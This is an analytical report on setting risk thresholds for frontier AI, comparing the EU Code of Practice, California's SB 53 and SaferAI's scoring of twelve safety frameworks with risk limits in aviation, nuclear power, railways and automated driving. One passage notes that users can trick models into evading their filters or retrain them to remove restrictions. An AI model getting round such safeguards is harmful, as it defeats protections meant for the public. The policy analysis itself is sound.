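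The Code's definition of best practice gives a small group of companies great influence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under it. If those companies all preferred a cheap test to a better one, their agreement could make the cheap test best practice.

The Code limits this influence by calling for more than best practice in many places. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, analyse how harm could arise, and estimate its probability and severity. They must also record why they chose a particular best practice or a more advanced method, and show that record to the AI Office on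 request.

These rules concern methods, and each company still sets its own risk tiers, though it must justify how they ensure that the risk from its model is acceptable. A company could use the most advanced tests available and still set its threshold too high. The AI Office can examine the justification, but the Code contains no number to compare with the company's choice.

The Code may influence practice well beyond Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, could indicate which norms will shape global expectations. A future committee on frontier AI would probably start from it, since it is the most detailed text that many leading companies have already accepted.

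### What California requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 requires less than the EU's Code. It requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but not to adopt any particular standard. A company could explain that it has reviewed ISO/IEC 42001, uses the rules on internal audits and rejects the rest.

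A company that departs from its published framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. These fines make voluntary commitments binding, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to limit what the company promises.

In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Legislators trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get some power to check. The aim is to gather evidence for later policies, because acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. But they also expect California's first implementation choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, to shape how the state handles AI risks for years.

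SB 53 leaves companies to judge when the industry has reached a consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's publications are an obvious source of evidence, but the Forum's members are among the companies the law regulates. If those members agreed on a weak practice, a developer could accurately report that it follows the consensus.

### A court that rejected an industry's custom

American courts have long had to decide what to do when everyone in an industry takes too little care, and the best-known answer comes from a case about two tugboats. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, and tugs that received it took shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers.

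In 1932, a federal appeals court found two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked reliable radios, although their owner could argue that it had done what most of the industry did. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires.

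Hand had good evidence that the custom was inadequate. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and its benefit was plain from the other tugs. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he expressed this kind of comparison as a formula. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so a company that omits the safeguard is negligent under the formula, even if none of its competitors use it.

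The reasoning could apply to AI developers. A developer that skips an affordable safeguard because its rivals skip it may have no defence if the safeguard would have prevented a disaster. Some AI developers, like the tug company that fitted radios, take precautions that others do not, and this is evidence that the others could have taken them too.

The *Hooper* judgment has limits as a check on industry practice. The court ruled four years after the barges sank, when money could still compensate the owners. A judgment after an epidemic would help much less, and the claimants would first have to prove that a model contributed to it. Courts also vary in how far they overrule custom. In medical malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally deferred to what doctors normally do.

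### Twelve frameworks measured against older industries

Researchers can judge an industry's practice before anyone is harmed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that has previously rated developers' safety policies.

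They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. For each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth, and then two more reviewed all the results. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

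Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24 per cent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, and Microsoft and Amazon 18 each. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16 per cent, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had for each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria. If company A scored 75 and 10 per cent, and company B scored 25 and 50, their averages would be 42.5 and 37.5. A company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would average 62.5.

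| Area | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The overall ceiling of 54 per cent is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying provisions their competitors already have. Stelling and colleagues argue, much as Hand did about radios, that companies can't easily dismiss a measure as impractical once another company has adopted it.

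But copying would not be enough to meet the benchmark. On the researchers' scale, 50 per cent means that a framework covers a subject moderately well but has important gaps. A company that followed only the practices most developers accept would probably score nearer the median than the ceiling, because the ceiling includes provisions that perhaps only one company has.

The results on thresholds are especially poor, with every company scoring below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Fines under SB 53 depend on that judgement, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

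The percentages rate the companies' public frameworks, not their safety. The researchers read only these documents, so a company with good private practices but a brief framework would score badly. They checked whether a company had a process but not how well it worked, and a company could score well for defining thresholds that were far too high. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

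The benchmark is itself a form of precedent, since it adapts older industries' methods to AI. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Someone who thinks aviation's methods suit AI badly can reasonably give the scores less weight. The lack of a stated risk tolerance would be harder to defend, because without one nobody can check whether a threshold is strict enough.

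### The risk of freezing early practice

A formal standard may preserve whatever companies were doing when the committee met, and that practice can quickly become outdated. OpenAI, for example, expanded its monitoring between July and November 2026. If a committee had made the earlier, partial monitoring a standard in June 2026, the normal five-year review would have come in 2031. A committee can revise a standard sooner, but its members must first agree to do so and then agree on a new text.

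An early standard may also favour the companies that helped to write it. If it requires a type of filter they already use, a newcomer with a different and better safeguard would have to install the filter anyway or persuade an auditor that its own method was equivalent. The EU's Code anticipates this problem and recognises that companies should get credit for other methods that are at least as safe and more efficient.

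But revising rules quickly does not always improve them. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A company can't change a formal standard on its own, and a committee has to put a proposed change to its members.

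Standards also contain duties that a developer might not choose. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored zero for internal audits, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* notes that the major risk-management standards make top management accountable for risk and separate bodies responsible for overseeing it. They also call for a justification for each choice of risk criteria, which developers often omit when they set thresholds.

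The developers' frameworks are ahead of formal standards in other respects. Some include tests by outside evaluators, which risk-management standards rarely mention, and channels for reporting serious incidents, which general standards such as ISO 31000 don't explicitly address. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues therefore recommend combining the frameworks and standards. They think a future standard for frontier AI should require companies to justify their thresholds and connect each one to the severity and likelihood of harm. It should also specify the possible responses to an evaluation, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to development.

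A committee could make those duties permanent and leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts update every few months. Companies would then have to keep justifying their thresholds even as the tests changed. The committee would still have to decide whether to set a maximum level of risk, as regulators in some older industries have done, or let each company keep choosing its own.

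## Safety levels and risk figures borrowed from other industries

Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have numerical limits on risk, and writers on AI safety often treat these industries as models. Ziosi and colleagues cite 2025 proposals by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Regulators in these industries set their limits by starting from the harm people already lived with, then scaling it down or dividing it up, rather than by working out from first principles how much danger is tolerable.

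### Aviation's one in a billion

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in *AMC 25.1309*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had historically happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours.
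3. It seems reasonable that systems in a new design should not cause serious accidents more often than that.
4. An aircraft has about a hundred "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls. Each gets an equal share of the total.

The calculation is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA divided by a hundred so that each team, such as the one responsible for the brakes, could check its own share of the overall limit. Engineers can't tell whether a design meets the overall limit until they have analysed every system together. EASA's guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. With two hundred failure conditions, each would be allowed half that rate.

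Only the third step concerns what is acceptable, and it rests on precedent rather than a judgment about how many deaths air travel is worth. EASA limits accidents per flight hour, not per year, so the number it tolerates grows with traffic. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, the limit allows about five serious accidents a year from system failures, and doubling the traffic would raise that to ten.

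Manufacturers can't fly a design long enough to show that it meets the limit. By the rule of 3/*n*, they would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to reach that total. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. Suppose a pump and its independent backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one pump failure in a thousand also disables the backup, perhaps through a shared power supply, the chance rises to about one in 100 million, which is ten times too high. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

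The method has never covered software. In its 1988 guidance on system design, the FAA said it was not feasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained in a program after testing. The industry standard DO-178C, which regulators accept for aircraft software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how severe the consequences of an error would be. Developers have to meet 71 objectives for specifying, writing and testing level A software, and 26 for level D. The standard states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate. A developer who promised a failure rate of one in a billion for an AI model would be promising something that aviation regulators don't require of an autopilot's code. The objectives would also be hard to apply to AI models, because many of them require engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement, which nobody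 can do for a model's parameters.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a sound risk limit can fail to protect people when a dangerous failure is put in the wrong severity class. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed unintended activation of this software as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. That class allows such a failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

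### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical goals in its 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*. It had debated how safe was safe enough since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The statement begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. The second goal is close to the comparison Chauncey Starr had made in 1969.

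The NRC then turned "no significant additional risk" into numbers:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, and of dying of cancer about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore come to 5 in 10 million a year for accidents and 2 in a million for cancer. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that just met the first goal, reactor accidents would kill one of them every 200 years on average.

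The NRC took the existing risks from data but chose the 0.1 per cent by judgement. It considered that level of risk low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. No calculation led it to choose 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, but readers can see exactly where it used judgement.

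The goals also need a link to something engineers can control. NRC staff drew such a link in a 2007 study on licensing future reactors (NUREG-1860). Using an earlier study of a plant in Virginia, they estimated that a large, early release of radioactive material would give a person nearby about a 3 per cent chance of a prompt death. If a plant has such a release no more than once in 100,000 years, the yearly risk is at most about 3 in 10 million, which is below the goal of 5 in 10 million. An operator can therefore work towards the limit on releases and leave the estimate of deaths to the regulator.

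The NRC also uses numerical limits when an operator wants to change a plant, which is much like releasing a slightly more capable model. Its *Regulatory Guide 1.174* limits both the marginal and the absolute risk of serious damage to the reactor's core. If a change adds less than one in a million to the yearly risk, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the total. If it adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the NRC will normally consider it only if the total stays below one in 10,000 a year. The NRC also asks operators to track the combined effect of their changes.

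Core meltdowns have been more frequent than calculated. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, more than twice the NRC's benchmark. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed in design, only one of the five was American, and the three at Fukushima shared a cause. But the industry can at least check its estimates against this record.

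The NRC's goals exclude sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. It said instead that it intended to keep them at their present, very low level. For deliberate harm, then, the regulator relied on precedent rather than calculation. This matters a great deal for AI because the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks also concern deliberate harm. A developer can borrow the NRC's 0.1 per cent, but the NRC never claimed that it could apply the figure to harm of this kind.

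### Three routes to approval on European railways

European railway engineers have used two general principles to decide how safe a new system must be. The standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, describes both as examples.

The French principle of "overall at least as good" applies to a transport system as a whole, so a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects if it is better in others. For instance, a driverless metro could have slightly more accidents at its doors if a reduction in collisions made up for them.

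The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children between about 5 and 15. The standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new transport system should not add noticeably to it. Since a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems, each is allowed a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The standard applies a stricter limit to systems that could kill many people in one accident.

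This derivation does not depend on how safe older trains were, so a railway's poor safety record can't lower the standard for its successor. But it still starts from an existing death rate, and the number 20 is about as arbitrary as EASA's hundred. Child mortality has also fallen to around 1 in 10,000 or lower in much of western Europe, so the same calculation would now give a limit of at most 1 in 200,000.

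EU law makes the choice between precedent and calculation explicit. Under *Regulation 402/2013*, a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show that it has controlled each hazard in one of three ways:

- **Codes of practice.** It follows rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard.
- **Comparison with a reference system.** It shows that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one.
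- **Explicit risk estimation.** It estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then compares the result with a limit.

The company chooses the route, and the independent body that checks its work may not impose one. A 2015 amendment sets figures for technical systems under the third route. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company does not have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. For failures that would typically affect only a few people and kill at least one, the figure is once in ten million hours.

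Under the reference route, the older system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, connections to other equipment and operating conditions must be similar to those of the new system. Where the new system differs, the company has to show in another way that it is equally safe. A train that regulators once approved but would now reject can't serve as a reference, which makes the rule stricter than 510(k) clearance for medical devices or the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

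### The careful and competent driver

Automated driving is the clearest case of regulators applying this method to AI. They had no earlier driverless cars to use as a reference, so they used human drivers.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the regulation uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided a crash, the automated system should too. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 19 metres in that time.

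Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the same idea to automated driving in general. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim has a long history, because British criminal law already judges dangerous driving against what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

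A careful driver is a higher standard than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres and careful ones cause 3. Automated cars that cause 4 would save lives if they replaced average drivers, but they would fail a test that requires them to match careful ones. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND found in simulations that allowing cars slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The opposing argument is that people won't accept being killed by a machine that makes mistakes a sober driver would have avoided, and that a public backlash could delay the technology for longer than a strict rule would.

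The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that is 2 deaths per billion kilometres.

Developers can check such a standard against experience, though it takes time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than American drivers. Data on less serious crashes accumulate faster. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 56.7 million miles. The company was assessing its own product, but US rules require it to report crashes,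 so outsiders can check much of the evidence.

A million cars running the same program all share its flaws, while a million human drivers mostly have different weaknesses. A bad update could also reach all the cars overnight. Deaths per hour don't reflect this danger until something goes wrong. The same danger applies to a widely used language model, because its flaws are present everywhere it is used.

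### Precedent inside a calculation

Each of the numerical limits combines something from the past with something that a regulator or committee chose.

| Limit | What the past supplies | What someone chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, per catastrophic failure condition | One serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them from systems | New designs should be no worse, with 100 failure conditions | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
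| US nuclear, prompt deaths | Accident risk of 5 in 10,000 a year | 0.1 per cent | 5 in 10 million a year |
| US nuclear, cancer | Cancer risk of 2 in 1,000 a year | 0.1 per cent | 2 in a million a year |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Lowest death rate of 2 in 10,000 a year | A twentieth for each technical system | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| EU automated vehicles | Road deaths in current vehicles | New vehicles should be comparable | 1 in 10 million per hour |

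All of these draw on precedent, so a critic of AI thresholds can't fairly object to comparison itself. A fair objection depends on whether the comparison is the whole argument or one input to a calculation.

When a threshold is calculated from precedent, people can change the precedent and see how the threshold changes. Flying has become much safer since the early jets, so EASA could start from one serious accident per ten million hours, and the same steps would then give one per ten billion. Updating the precedent can also give odd results. About 227,000 Americans died in accidents in 2022, or nearly 7 in 10,000, partly because of drug overdoses. Recalculating the NRC's goal from that rate would raise the permitted risk of death from reactors by about a third. Few people would defend that increase, and they can easily see that the problem comes from tying the goal to a baseline that changes.

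A threshold justified only by precedent leaves much less to dispute. If EASA's rule had said only that a new airliner must not be "significantly" more dangerous than the airliners of 1960, engineers at rival companies could have interpreted it very differently, and nobody could have worked out from it how reliable a hydraulic pump had to be. AI thresholds that compare a model with the tools of 2021 have nearly the same problem.

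Showing the calculation does not make its starting point acceptable. *Acceptable Risk* objects that people often tolerate dangers because they have no alternative, and that objection applies to the accident rates of early jets too. But showing the calculation lets a passenger who thinks those rates were too high see which number to dispute.

### Biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories

Developers and legislators have also borrowed the practice of sorting dangerous things into levels, with stricter precautions at higher levels. Anthropic said in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels. Models at the first level, such as a program that only played chess, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Models at the second showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond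 what a search engine could provide. Models at the third substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left the fourth and higher levels undefined until its models came closer to them.

The biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Level 4 is for microbes such as the Ebola virus, which often kills and had no vaccine or treatment when the levels were introduced. The manual is advisory, but other rules can make its precautions compulsory.

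Experts assigned these levels by judgement, considering how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat the disease. They did not calculate the levels from a tolerable number of infections, but they did have a long record of accidents to guide them. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of infection acquired in laboratories. Fewer than a fifth could be traced to a known accident, which helped direct attention to invisible hazards such as contaminated air.

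The US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories are closer to a derivation. They run in the opposite direction, from category 3, where an accident would have only local effects, to category 1, where it could seriously affect people outside the site. The department's 1992 standard set the boundary for category 3 at the amount of material that could expose someone 30 metres away to 10 rem of radiation, about 16 times what an average American now receives in a year. The boundary for category 2 was the amount that could expose someone 100 metres away to 1 rem. The department calculated both amounts for each radioactive substance. For plutonium-239, they were 8.4 grams for category 3 and 900 grams for category 2. Precedent was an input here too, because the department took its approach to doses partly from existing rules of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency.

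AI developers have no measure of danger comparable to the weight of plutonium, which a nuclear facility's operator can use to look up the material's category. Training compute is easy to count but predicts specific dangers poorly. Users can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools, whereas a microbe or a gram of plutonium stays much the same from year to year. Anthropic could copy the idea that protections should increase with danger, but it had to invent the boundaries between levels and the protections for each. It has since moved away from fixed levels.

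*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have government bodies rather than companies set AI hazard levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The proposal names the nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels as its models. Its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

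The proposal answers the objection that developers judge their own models, and checking the levels against incidents would give the agencies some evidence for them, which the companies' thresholds lack. But it doesn't specify how many levels there should be, what would place a model in each, or how much risk should remain after safeguards. The Department of Energy could decide how to assign levels for plutonium because physicists knew how radiation spreads and what it does to the body. The agencies would have six months to find an equally useful basis for assigning AI models to levels, and they might well fall back on the thresholds that developers already use.

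### Accident records, stable designs and independent regulators

The older industries could make these calculations partly because they had been counting accidents for decades. Aviation investigators usually recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, publish what they find, and compare it with earlier cases. AI has a growing list of incidents but no known catastrophe of the kind its thresholds concern, so there is no past rate to multiply by a tenth or by 0.1 per cent.

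Products in aviation and nuclear power change slowly. An airliner may stay in production for decades, with regulators reviewing each major modification, and many American reactors have run for more than 40 years. Experience with one aircraft is therefore a good guide to the next one off the production line. A frontier model, by contrast, may have a successor within months that is trained by different methods and connected to different tools.

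The third advantage is an independent regulator, which neither industry had from the start. Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then split up the commission and gave regulation to the new NRC, because critics doubted that one agency could do both jobs honestly. Independence can also weaken over time. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees.

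AI developers in the United States have no comparable regulator. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The lack of a regulator is the easiest of the three gaps to close, because Congress could create one much faster than the industry could accumulate decades of accident data.

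The November proposal would put federal examiners inside the companies with full access to facilities and models, much as the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. OpenAI's new outside assessors have less freedom. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

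Even with complete access, the assessors would lack a public authority's standard for how much risk OpenAI may leave in place. If they found a gap in the company's monitoring, they could compare it with OpenAI's own policy. A nuclear inspector who finds a faulty valve can compare the plant with requirements that the NRC wrote, and the NRC can estimate how much the fault adds to the risk of a meltdown.

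## Calculating a threshold from a tolerable level of harm

A public authority could give AI assessors the standard they lack by deciding how much harm is tolerable and working out from that which capabilities a model may have. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI make the main case for this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They want companies to define a risk threshold first and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

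### Why start from harm

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, and seldom how likely one was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if an attacker faces other obstacles.

Setting each threshold by separate judgement can make thresholds inconsistent. A company that does this for cyberattacks and biological weapons may accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without knowing it. If it expresses both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths a year, it can limit them to the same level.

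A risk threshold also commits a company to a limit before it sees the results, which matters because companies have strong reasons to find a risk acceptable once they have a finished model to sell. Because the threshold limits harm without prescribing particular safeguards, companies benefit from finding cheaper or better ones.

A regulator can set two thresholds instead of one. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

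### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a government will tolerate an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year that someone carries out a mass-casualty attack because of a particular AI model. The government assumes that people make 20 serious attempts a year and use the model in half of them.

The model can then affect 10 attempts. If it raises each attempt's chance of success by *d*, it adds about 10 × *d* to the yearly chance of an attack. The largest permitted rise is therefore 0.001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000 per attempt. In general, the permitted rise is the tolerated added risk divided by the number of attempts the model helps.

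| Change to the example | Attempts that get help | Permitted rise in success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every attempt uses the model | 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Safeguards deny help to nine users in ten | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Government tolerates only 1 in a million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |

Ten times as many attempts would cut the permitted rise to a tenth, even for the same model, so testing the model alone cannot determine how large a rise to permit.

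A rise of 1 in 10,000 in attackers' success rate is proportionally larger when fewer attempts succeed without the model. If 5 attempts in 10,000 succeed without it, the model can raise that to 6, an increase of a fifth, and stay within the limit. If only 1 in 100,000 succeeds, the same limit allows the model to make attackers 11 times as successful.

The example also assumes that the model doesn't encourage anyone new to try. Suppose it led to ten more attempts a year, each with the same 5 in 10,000 chance as before. Those attempts would add about 5 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, five times the tolerated amount, even if the model's advice were useless.

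### From the permitted rise to a test score

Developers can't test how often mass-casualty attacks succeed, so the government still has to connect its limit to something developers can measure. One way is to divide an attack into steps. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of completing the hardest step and a 1 per cent chance of completing all the others, which gives the overall chance of 5 in 10,000. Under the limit, a model that helps only with the hardest step may raise the chance of completing it from 5 to at most 6 per cent. A model that helps equally with two steps may raise the chance of completing each by only about a tenth.

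Researchers could look for such a rise in a trial with volunteers, but they would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In practice, the government would have to ask experts how much a model with a given test score could help an attacker. If they thought a model scoring 40 on some benchmark would give an attacker a 5.5 per cent chance of succeeding at the hardest step, and a model scoring 50 would give a 6 per cent chance, the capability threshold would be 50. The government might choose a lower score in case the experts were wrong.

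### Safeguards and safety margins

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes the effect of safeguards in the calculation. It links a tolerated level of risk to a measurable threshold for danger, such as a test score, and another for safeguards, such as how often filters stop harmful requests. Once a developer has set any two of these three, the third follows.

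In the example, a model that raised each attacker's chance by 1 in 1,000 would be ten times over the limit if all ten attackers got its help. It would meet the limit if safeguards denied help to nine of them. Under the Campos framework, a developer that can't meet the limit must pause development until it can.

Like Collman and colleagues, Campos and colleagues found no developer that stated its tolerance explicitly. They argue that every developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance, but that most outsiders can't work it out. In principle, they want regulators to set the level through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

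Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) have less confidence in safeguards. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, they argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can trick a model into evading its filters or retrain it to remove its restrictions. The model in the example would exceed such a threshold however good its filters seemed.

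They also want a margin of safety, so a developer should act when a model increases risk substantially, before the increase becomes severe. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert.

A developer can also create a margin by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the plausible range for a model's effect, instead of with its best estimate. With the limit set at a doubling of the chances, the 2025 biology trial's best estimate was below the limit, but the upper end of its range was above it. Raman and colleagues say that when the range includes the limit, a larger study should follow.

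However, the Berkeley threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is itself a comparison. A model reaches it by being "substantially more useful" than baseline sources such as internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. They say that their thresholds should ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood, but they don't supply either for weapons. They reject existing AI models as the baseline because they fear the same build-up of risk as Alaga and Chen.

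### Why the estimates should not decide alone

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Accident data is scarce, and the relevant information is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to attack and what resources those people have.

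In the worked example, if the number of attempts could be anywhere from 2 to 200, and the share that use the model anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, the permitted rise could be anywhere from 1 in 500 down to 1 in 150,000, a 300-fold range before anyone has estimated what the model can do.

Companies could use this uncertainty to produce the low estimates they want. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. They also suggest bringing in people from outside the company. A regulator might also have to make its own estimates.

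If an estimate exceeds a risk threshold, a company might still have to run more thorough tests or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto a release. But the proposal lets a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

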